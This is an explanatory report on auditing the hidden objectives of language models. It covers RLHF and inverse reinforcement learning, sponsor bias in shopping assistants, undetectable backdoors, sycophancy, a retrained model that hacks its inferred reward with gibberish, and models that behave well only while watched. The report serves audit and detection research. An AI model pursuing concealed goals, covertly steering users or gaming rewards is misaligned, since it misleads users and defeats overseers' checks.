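# Auditing the Implicit Goals of Language Models: Inferring Hidden Objectives from Behaviour, and the Limits of Doing So

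## Goals, stated rules and what an audit looks for

A language model is a program that generates text. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has trained further to give people useful answers. Companies write rules for how their assistants should behave, in a public specification, a usage policy or the instructions they place ahead of a conversation. But training uses examples and numerical scores, which can push a model towards something the rules leave out or even forbid. An audit of implicit goals is an attempt to find out what a model is in effect optimising. A model's implicit goal is the objective that best explains its behaviour across many situations, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

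Suppose a shop runs an assistant that helps people choose kitchen equipment. Its published rules require recommendations to be accurate, polite and within the customer's budget. Five food mixers would suit a typical customer equally well, so an unbiased assistant would recommend each about 20% of the time. This assistant recommends the one made by a sponsor 23% of the time. Each recommendation follows the rules, so an auditor can detect the bias only by counting recommendations across many conversations.

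The example is hypothetical. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a survey of how companies had documented advertising in their assistants by May 2026, reports that ads commonly appear as clearly labelled sponsored units. OpenAI, which shows ads in ChatGPT, lists "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" among its advertising principles.

### Checking rules and auditing goals

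An auditor checks rules by deciding, one output at a time, whether the rules allow it. OpenAI does this with Model Spec Evals, a suite of test scenarios built to cover as many assertions as possible from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. To audit goals, an auditor looks across many outputs for a single aim that would explain the pattern.

The two jobs overlap, because some rules are about aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the section "No other objectives", bars the assistant from optimising for the company's revenue. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading. A compliant answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, while an answer that tells the user to upgrade breaks the rule. A grader can catch that violation in one transcript, but the mixer assistant could break the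 same kind of rule without ever producing a transcript that a grader would fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that some of the company's commitments "go beyond directly measurable model behavior to training intent", and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

A sponsor can also influence which questions an assistant asks before it recommends a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to examine an assistant that prefers to ask about the one attribute on which the sponsor's product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answer, but another product can still be better for that customer, who cared more about something the assistant never raised. A checker who compares the recommendation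 with the conversation will find nothing wrong. Because the test involved no real shoppers, it can show that this kind of influence works but not how much anyone loses by it.

Chance also makes a model's goals harder to infer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, notes that the same request can return different products on different tries. A single mention of the sponsor is therefore weak evidence that the model favours it. The auditor needs to measure how often the model mentions the sponsor and compare that rate with a baseline.

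### How training sets an objective, and where it can shift

An objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to increase. A standard way of giving an assistant one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes roughly like this:

1. The developer starts from a model that already writes fluent text and keeps an unaltered copy of it, the reference model.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answers they prefer.
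3. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a score, with preferred answers scoring higher.
4. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, and penalises it for drifting too far from the reference model.

In symbols, the developer looks for the assistant π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

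Here x is a prompt, y an answer, and r(x,y) the reward model's score, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term measures how far the assistant's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the assistant's own answers. β sets how heavily this movement is penalised, so a smaller β lets the assistant move further from the reference model to get a higher score.

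The best possible assistant under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). In the mixer example, if every answer that names the sponsor earns a bonus δ, the odds of naming the sponsor rise by a factor of exp(δ/β). A bonus of only one fifth of β therefore raises the probability from 20% to 23.4%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 2,300 answers from the assistant and as many from a copy without the bonus.

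The reward represents human approval, which is a proxy for usefulness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system trained this way, without further constraints, probably has an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means. For example, it could use an authoritative tone to make a wrong answer look right.

This report uses "objective perturbation" to mean a deliberate or accidental change to what a model is optimised for, relative to its declared objective. The field has no settled name for this. Such a change can enter through the preference data. If raters like flattery, or someone slips in comparisons that favour a brand, the reward model learns to score flattery or the brand more highly, and training passes that preference on to the language model. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists excessive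 mirroring of users' beliefs among the side effects of RLHF, and mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for its sycophancy.

A model can also acquire an unintended goal through the weighting of its reward. Developers can add several scores together, such as one for helpfulness and one for users' ratings. Raising the weight on the ratings changes which answer counts as best, even though no new score has been added. Later fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, can also introduce an unintended goal into a model whose RLHF was sound, and the company that does it may not be the one that built the model.

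An operator can change a model's behaviour without training it by using the system prompt, text placed ahead of the conversation that users usually do not see. This changes the model's instructions and not its learned parameters, but the result for the customer can be the same as if the model had been trained. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how large the effect can be. Each of 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who used a search engine that moved sponsored titles up the page, 22.4% picked one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only showed sponsored titles first, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. The researchers used five frontier models and found no significant differences between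 them.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a soft nudge from the operator was enough to make most of 23 models recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price, according to a follow-up study, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The follow-up tested four prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The strongest cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open-source models. This helps users, but an auditor may phrase a test question in a similar way and so miss the behaviour.

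### Three senses of "goal"

A language model's "goal" can mean its training objective, the reward function that would explain its behaviour, or an aim represented inside the model, and the evidence for each is different.

Anyone who has the training code, the reward model and the preference data can find the training objective in them, or at least the score that the developer used.

An observer has to infer the explanatory reward function from an agent's behaviour, preferably in a wide range of situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer searches for a reward function under which the agent's actions would be optimal, or nearly so. The term "implicit goal" refers to this kind of inferred function. The inference is inherently limited because different reward functions can provably fit the same behaviour equally well.

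An aim inside the model would be a pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that encodes an outcome and steers the output towards it. Researchers look for such patterns with probes, small classifiers trained to read specific information from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can, for example, alter the activations and see how the output changes.

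Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that no established method exists for attributing goals to language model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they compared behaviour with internal evidence in a very simple setting. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a maze in text form and told it to reach a goal square. Some mazes also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. An observer who saw only the moves might reasonably infer a small reward for keys, although the task offered none.

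The researchers then probed the activations and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so a move that looks like a mistake in the real maze may be sensible if the agent's map is slightly wrong. But the location of a square is about the easiest goal to decode, and a probe for "favour the sponsor" would be much harder to build and to trust.

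A model's goal in one sense can differ from its goal in another for several reasons. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which systems trained to perfect accuracy pursued different goals in situations unlike those in training. A model may also fail to act on an incentive because training was too short or used too little data. It may pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages even if no reward favoured such phrasing. Behaviour may also be a poor guide to internal goals. Arghal and colleagues note that consistent failure can mean a lack of ability, and that a model with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever that was useful to it. In the mixer case, a 23% rate could come from a bonus in the reward, but it could equally come from a brand name that is common in the training text, with no sponsor term anywhere.

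### What auditors can get hold of

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to measure the 23%, but not to know what the figure should have been. The figure may also not apply to the system the auditor cares about. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* examines whether auditors can rely on the programming interface that companies sell to software developers when they want to audit the consumer chatbot, which may run the same model with a different system prompt and different tools.

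A reference model, here an earlier copy of the audited model, provides the missing baseline. If the earlier copy names the sponsor's mixer 20% of the time, something changed between the two versions. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone intended the change, and it misses any bias the earlier copy already had.

White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so the auditor can run probes and intervene on what the model computes. Training data and the reward model provide direct evidence about the training objective. The auditor can search the comparisons for a favoured brand, or use the reward model to score two answers that differ only in the brand name. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. If the tilt towards the brand appears between two checkpoints, the auditor knows which stretch of training to examine.

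None of this covers a bias introduced by the system prompt. To find that, an auditor needs the prompt itself and preferably the logs. Salvi and colleagues remark that conversational systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs, which outsiders seldom get. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that social media companies have little reason to admit researchers who might show that their recommender systems manipulate people. By then, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code but not the model weights, the part most useful for such an audit.

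### Influence and manipulation

The mixer assistant matters because it may change what people buy. In these audits, psychological influence means any change in a person's beliefs, feelings or choices caused by interacting with the model. Much of this influence is welcome, as when a tutoring program changes what pupils believe about fractions. Carroll and colleagues use four criteria (incentive, intent, harm and covertness) to distinguish manipulation from other influence, but they don't claim that these form an agreed definition.

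A system has an incentive to influence the person if doing so would increase its reward in training. An auditor can check for this by drawing the training set-up as a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. The evidence for an incentive is in the training set-up, not in a transcript, and an incentive does not prove that the model acts on it.

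Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about minds or moral status. A transcript helps if it includes reasoning that mentions the sponsor, but companies often withhold the model's reasoning. A better test is to change the circumstances. If customers start ignoring the first product named and the assistant starts naming the sponsor's mixer second, accident becomes a poor explanation for the mixer's placement.

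Establishing harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, then judging which outcome was better for the person. The e-book experiment shows how hard this can be. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

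A transcript is most useful for judging the criterion of covertness, because it shows whether the assistant disclosed the sponsorship. But covertness depends on what the person is aware of, and disclosure does not guarantee awareness. Salvi and colleagues warned one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which products it favoured. The warned group averaged 35.1% on the resulting accuracy score, compared with 9.5% for the group whose chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent. Some people may not have counted openly labelled promotion as bias. Even so, 55.5% of the warned group chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly different from the 61.2% among people who received no warning.

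## Why behaviour does not fix a single objective

Inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, long predates the auditing of language models. The observer usually knows the agent's possible situations (states), what it can do in each (actions) and what each action leads to. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of this set as a key problem. The set always includes a constant reward, because if every action earns the same amount, no policy does better than any other. Under a constant reward, an assistant is optimal whether it recommends the sponsor's mixer to everyone or never mentions it. More observations can't rule out a constant reward, because it fits any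 behaviour.

Ng and Russell suggested preferring candidate rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant reward, but the agent's real reward may not have a wide margin. If it includes a small sponsor bonus, for example, an assistant that ignored the sponsor would earn almost as much. Another approach is to keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models.

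### Telling aims from mistakes

Ng and Russell's observer assumes that the agent acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to recover both p and R from it.

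Without further assumptions, any reward fits any policy, because for every policy π, one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is. In the mixer example, an assistant that names the sponsor 23% of the time might value the sponsor's sales and pursue them competently. It might value the customer's interests but have a bias towards brand names that were common in its training text. Or it might want the sponsor to fail and be very bad at bringing that about. Watching the assistant in more situations doesn't identify its reward, because the observer can always adjust the planner to fit.

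The obvious reply is that the last of these stories is silly, and that an observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that several absurd explanations of a policy are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner follows the policy regardless.
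- The reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

These absurd explanations are short because they add very little to the information that any explanation of a policy needs to produce it. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes very little extra code. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that wants the opposite and consistently acts against its wishes.

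These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negation, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple account of them. This is good evidence that a reasonable explanation is long, but weaker evidence that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. The problem with the reversed sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

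Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. They were writing about people. An auditor of a language model has an advantage over someone studying a person if the developer documented the process that turned a reward into the model's behaviour, since that process corresponds to the planner.

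### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even if the observer knows the planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each. It identifies which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. No algorithm can use the data to distinguish two rewards that differ only by such a change.

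| What the observer has | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The behaviour of an agent whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action depends on its outcome |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Only the reward for events that can't happen |
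| Noiseless comparisons between pieces of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a score and γ is the agent's discount factor. The additions cancel over a whole sequence of moves, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

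Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A rater who always picks the better of two answers reveals which is better, but not by how much. If the rater makes more mistakes when the answers are close, the error rate indicates the size of the gap. In the standard model of such mistakes, picking the better answer 73% of the time implies a gap of one unit, and 99% implies a gap of 4.6 units. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the mistakes following exactly that model, and on observing each comparison many times.

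The ambiguity about outcomes matters for audits of psychological influence. Suppose an assistant can give a flattering reply, which pleases 80% of users, or a plain one, which pleases 50%. One developer gives a reward of 1 whenever the user is pleased. Another gives 0.8 for every flattering reply and 0.5 for every plain one, whatever the user feels. Each reply has the same expected reward under both schemes, so both lead to the same behaviour, and an auditor cannot tell which scheme the developer used from any number of transcripts from these users. But only the first scheme gives the assistant an incentive to affect how users feel.

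To tell the schemes apart, an auditor needs to test the assistant with users who respond differently to flattery. If flattery pleases only 20% of a group, the best policy for that group is to stop flattering them under the first scheme but to continue under the second. The test works only if the assistant can recognise such users and has learned to adapt to them, because an assistant that has learned to flatter all users alike will continue under either scheme.

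Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different consequences in a new environment, a reward inferred in the old one may be essentially unconstrained, even with unlimited data. A goal inferred from test conversations is therefore not guaranteed to hold in conversations with people who react differently. But the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the auditor's question. Data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

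### What RLHF adds

RLHF narrows the possibilities because it connects the reward to the model's behaviour through a known formula. Bou and colleagues treat a prompt as a state and a complete answer as a single action. In full, the best policy for a prompt x is then

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

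Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Taking logarithms in the definition of π\* and rearranging gives the reward:

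$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two of those answers. An auditor who has both models can therefore calculate how much higher the reward was for one answer than for the other, without seeing the reward model. The auditor can't calculate whether answers to one prompt earned more overall than answers to another. This ambiguity is the single-step case of potential shaping.

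The formula relies on four assumptions: the auditor knows the reference model, knows β and has the full probabilities, and training reached its optimum.

Inferring the reward depends most on knowing the reference model. For any reward r′ with finite values, the observed model π is optimal if the reference was proportional to π(y|x)·exp(−r′(x,y)/β). An auditor who knows nothing about the reference therefore faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, that every reward fits the behaviour. If the auditor assumes the wrong reference, the inferred reward will also reflect any difference between the assumed and actual references.

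If the auditor has both models but doesn't know β, they can infer only the ratio r/β from behaviour. A bonus of 0.02 with β at 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.2 with β at 1. The auditor can still rank the answers to a prompt by reward, but can't measure the bonus or subtract the declared reward to see what is left.

The formula also requires the probability of each complete answer under both models. An auditor with the weights can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens, but one who sees only the text has to estimate it by sampling, and a long answer will almost never appear twice. In practice, the auditor can sort answers into groups, such as those that name the sponsor and those that don't. This provides information only about that distinction, so the auditor can miss a bonus for something else.

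The formula assumes that training reached its optimum, which is rarely exactly true. It also gives a result for any two models that assign some probability to the same answers, even if no reward was used to turn one into the other. If a company fine-tunes an assistant on a sponsor's brochures, or tells it in the system prompt to promote the sponsor's product, the formula will show an apparent bonus for naming the product. This bonus is a reasonable description of an implicit goal, but it doesn't reveal the training objective. It may also fail to predict what further training would do, or how the model would answer unfamiliar prompts.

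This is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that no model of how a reward produces behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The important question is how much error the inference can tolerate.

### How many outputs reveal a small bonus

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations are this report's own. Before training, a shop's assistant names a sponsor's product in 10% of its answers. The developer then adds 0.02 to the reward for each answer that names the product. With β at 0.1, the odds of a mention rise by a factor of exp(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22, which brings the rate to just under 12%.

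An auditor who knows the exact rates can calculate the bonus without collecting any answers. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.178 for answers that name the product and −0.022 for answers that don't. Multiplying the difference, 0.2, by β gives the bonus of 0.02.

An auditor who sees only text needs a large sample. The average evidence from one answer that the model has changed is the divergence between the two models. For a small bonus δ and an original rate q, it is approximately

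$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right)^2 q(1-q)=\tfrac12\times 0.2^2\times 0.09=0.0018$$

The log-likelihood ratios of independent answers add. Suppose the auditor wants a set of answers that is 20 times as probable under the altered model as under the reference model. The ratios must then sum to ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 1,700 answers on average. Without the approximation, the divergence is 0.0020 per answer and the auditor needs about 1,500. Halving the bonus makes the required sample about four times as large.

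These figures apply when the auditor already knows both rates. If the auditor also has to measure the original rate, they need about 4,000 answers from each model for the same significance level and chance of detection as in the mixer example.

Now suppose the bonus applies to only one prompt in 1,000, such as requests for wedding presents. The two models behave identically on all other prompts, so those answers provide no evidence. The average divergence is 1,000 times smaller, so the auditor needs about 1.7 million answers. This assumes the auditor can recognise the relevant prompts. An auditor who counted mentions across all prompts would have to detect a rise from 10% to 10.002%, which would take more than a billion answers.

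An auditor who guesses the right topic needs far fewer answers. Asking only about wedding presents brings the number back down to about 1,700. But an auditor who tries hundreds of topics will find some apparent biases by chance, and false alarms can easily outnumber real findings when the behaviour is rare.

Without a reference model, neither 10% nor 12% looks abnormal, and even 1.7 million answers would not show whether the developer had added a bonus.

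### Alterations that no efficient test can find

The developer in this example did not try to hide the bonus. Someone who deliberately alters a model may be able to hide the change from any practical test.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly changing the input. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, even though the model passes all the bank's accuracy tests.

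Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient observer with only black-box access and no key can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. This is true even if the observer can query both versions. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can feasibly forge. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to an observer with unlimited computing power.

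The white-box results are stronger but cover fewer models. For two methods of training simple models, an observer who has the complete model and its training data still can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), can't be solved efficiently.

Hidden goals in language models may still be detectable despite these theorems. The theorems are about classifiers, and the white-box results cover much simpler models than the ones behind commercial assistants. The theorems also require the inputs that trigger the backdoor to be extremely rare in normal use. A bonus that raises mentions from 10% to 12% across all customers does not meet this condition, because it changes ordinary conversations, and an auditor with a reference model can find it by sampling. The black-box theorem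 is a more serious obstacle to certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour at all, because passing any number of efficient tests would not rule out a backdoor.

In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) examines attacks in which the secret rule for triggering a backdoor enters training only through the labels on the training examples, including attacks on RLHF that tamper with the preference comparisons. Kaneko proves that such an attack can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage over a defender with white-box access. Training that teaches a model the secret rule is itself a way to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

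Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the secret was a rule that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

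The result is less reassuring for an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything, because it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they trigger the behaviour, which an auditor may not have at the start of an investigation. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly.

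Because detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss safeguards that don't depend on it. For example, the company that trains a model could provide a mathematical proof that it followed an agreed procedure. Such a proof suits a client who has already designed the training and only needs someone else's computers. The approach is much harder to use when the client also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

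## Inferring a reward function from outputs: the Alignment Auditor

An auditor with outputs from a model before and after training can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward from the difference. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then searched for a function that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the earlier one by a wide margin. The best functions classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

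The search returns one function, which depends on when the search stops. Joselowitz and colleagues made sixty passes through the training loop for the smaller model and got sixty functions. Eight of them did about equally well at classification, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer can pick the function that suits the task. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used, and a method that reports only one function hides the fact that others perform about as well.

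Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns every candidate reward a probability based on how well it explains the evidence. Cai, Yuan and colleagues used a version of it to train models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. Bou and colleagues turned the approach into an auditing method, the Alignment Auditor, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. All five had also worked on *Insights from the Inverse*.

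### From paired outputs to a range of rewards

The auditor collects two outputs for each prompt, o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the baseline, a copy of the model without the training under investigation. A frozen language model converts each output into a list of numerical features, φ(o), by averaging its internal representations of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(o) = θᵀφ(o), so inferring the reward means inferring the weights θ.

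To connect the weights to the data, Bou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of noisy comparisons:

$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big)}$$

The constant α sets how sharply a difference in reward affects the choice.

Nobody actually compared the two outputs. The method simply treats the trained model's output as the preferred one. This looks like a shortcut, but the RLHF formula justifies it under certain conditions. Suppose someone shows the auditor two outputs, a and b, and says that one came from each model. If the trained model π_E is the optimum of RLHF and the baseline π_B was its reference model, the odds that a came from the trained model are

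$$\frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_B(b)}{\pi_E(b)\,\pi_B(a)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with α equal to 1/β. Fitting the reward therefore amounts to learning to distinguish the trained model's outputs from the baseline's. If training also shortened the model's sentences or made it use a particular phrase more often, those differences will appear in the inferred reward.

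Before looking at any pairs, the auditor assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight. This is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the pairs to give the posterior, a distribution over all the weights that remain plausible. The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family. In their family, q, each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of the others. They choose the means and variances that maximise

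$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the weights explain the pairs 𝒟 well, and the second penalises distance from the prior.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal batches and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They track the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures how widely the plausible rewards still vary. In this approximation, it is the sum of the log variances. They interpret a steady fall, which they call posterior contraction, as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and a rise as a sign of conflicting data or a badly specified reward.

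The Alignment Auditor also divides the uncertainty about each prediction into noise and ignorance. Suppose two rewards are equally plausible. If both give an output a 50% chance of being preferred, more data won't reduce the uncertainty. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which reward is right. The total entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.69 in both cases. In the first case all of it is noise, while in the second 0.20 is noise and 0.49 is ignorance.

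Finally, the auditor retrains the baseline with RLHF, using the average of the final posterior as the reward. If the inferred reward is good, the retrained model should resemble the model under audit.

### How well it recovered a known reward

Bou and colleagues tested the method on models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts known to draw out toxic text, and the models wrote continuations of about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. The true reward was a public toxicity classifier, so they could compare the inferred reward with a known answer. On a set of high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the baselines' continuations were toxic, and after training that share fell to 2% or less for most of the models.

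The inferred reward's average scores for toxic and non-toxic texts differed by 1.325 standard deviations for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 1.821 for one with 8 billion. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best single cut-off would misclassify about 25% of texts for the smaller model and 18% for the larger. Some of the smallest models were "calibrated but uninformative", meaning their stated probabilities were reliable but did little to separate good outputs from bad.

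The method was less accurate on helpfulness, at 0.725 to 0.729. Toxic text often contains recognisable words, but judging helpfulness usually requires knowing what the user wanted. Many objectives that would worry an auditor, such as winning a user's trust, are more like helpfulness in this respect.

The predictions for pairs of outputs became almost certain, with median entropy falling from about 0.2 after one round to nearly zero by the third. Knowing only whether each output was toxic could not justify this much certainty. If 26% of the baseline's outputs and 2% of the trained model's were toxic, an auditor with only that information could pick out the trained model's output at most 62% of the time. The inferred reward must therefore reflect more than whether an output is toxic, unless Bou and colleagues selected pairs in which the baseline's output was toxic. It may have captured small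 differences in the classifier's score, which would be a success. It may also have captured habits of style that the training produced by accident, which an auditor could mistake for part of the objective.

Retraining provides better evidence because it puts the inferred reward to use. When trained on the reward from the first round, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to hack it, raising its score without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. It continued one prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. When trained on the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent continuations, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier.

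The hacking shows how ambiguity about a reward can matter in practice. The first round used a fifth of the pairs, which were consistent with many rewards that scored ordinary text similarly but gibberish differently. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to produce gibberish that the inferred reward scored highly. A test on ordinary text would probably have missed this flaw, so retraining is a valuable part of the audit.

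But retraining checks only the average of the posterior, not whether the range of rewards around it is right. It also measures success by toxicity, so if the original training had included a small bonus for naming a sponsor as well as a penalty for toxicity, a model retrained without the bonus could still match the original's toxicity figures.

### What a narrowing posterior can show

Bou and colleagues report a log-determinant of −196 after one round of inference and −897 after sequential rounds. They present this contraction of the posterior as direct evidence that the method reduces ambiguity. The strength of that evidence depends on why the posterior contracts.

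For the approximation they use, setting the derivative of 𝓛 with respect to each variance to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{0,i}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_n \mathbb{E}_q\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{n,i})^2$$

Here σ²₀,ᵢ is the variance of weight i at the start of the round and σ²ᵢ is its variance at the end. For pair n, pₙ is the predicted probability that the trained model's output is preferred, and Δφₙ,ᵢ is the difference between the two outputs on feature i. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no variance can rise. The posterior would still narrow if someone randomly swapped which output in each pair counted as preferred. The factor pₙ(1−pₙ) is largest when pₙ is 50%, so a pair can narrow the posterior more when the reward gives no clear prediction than when it gives a confident one.

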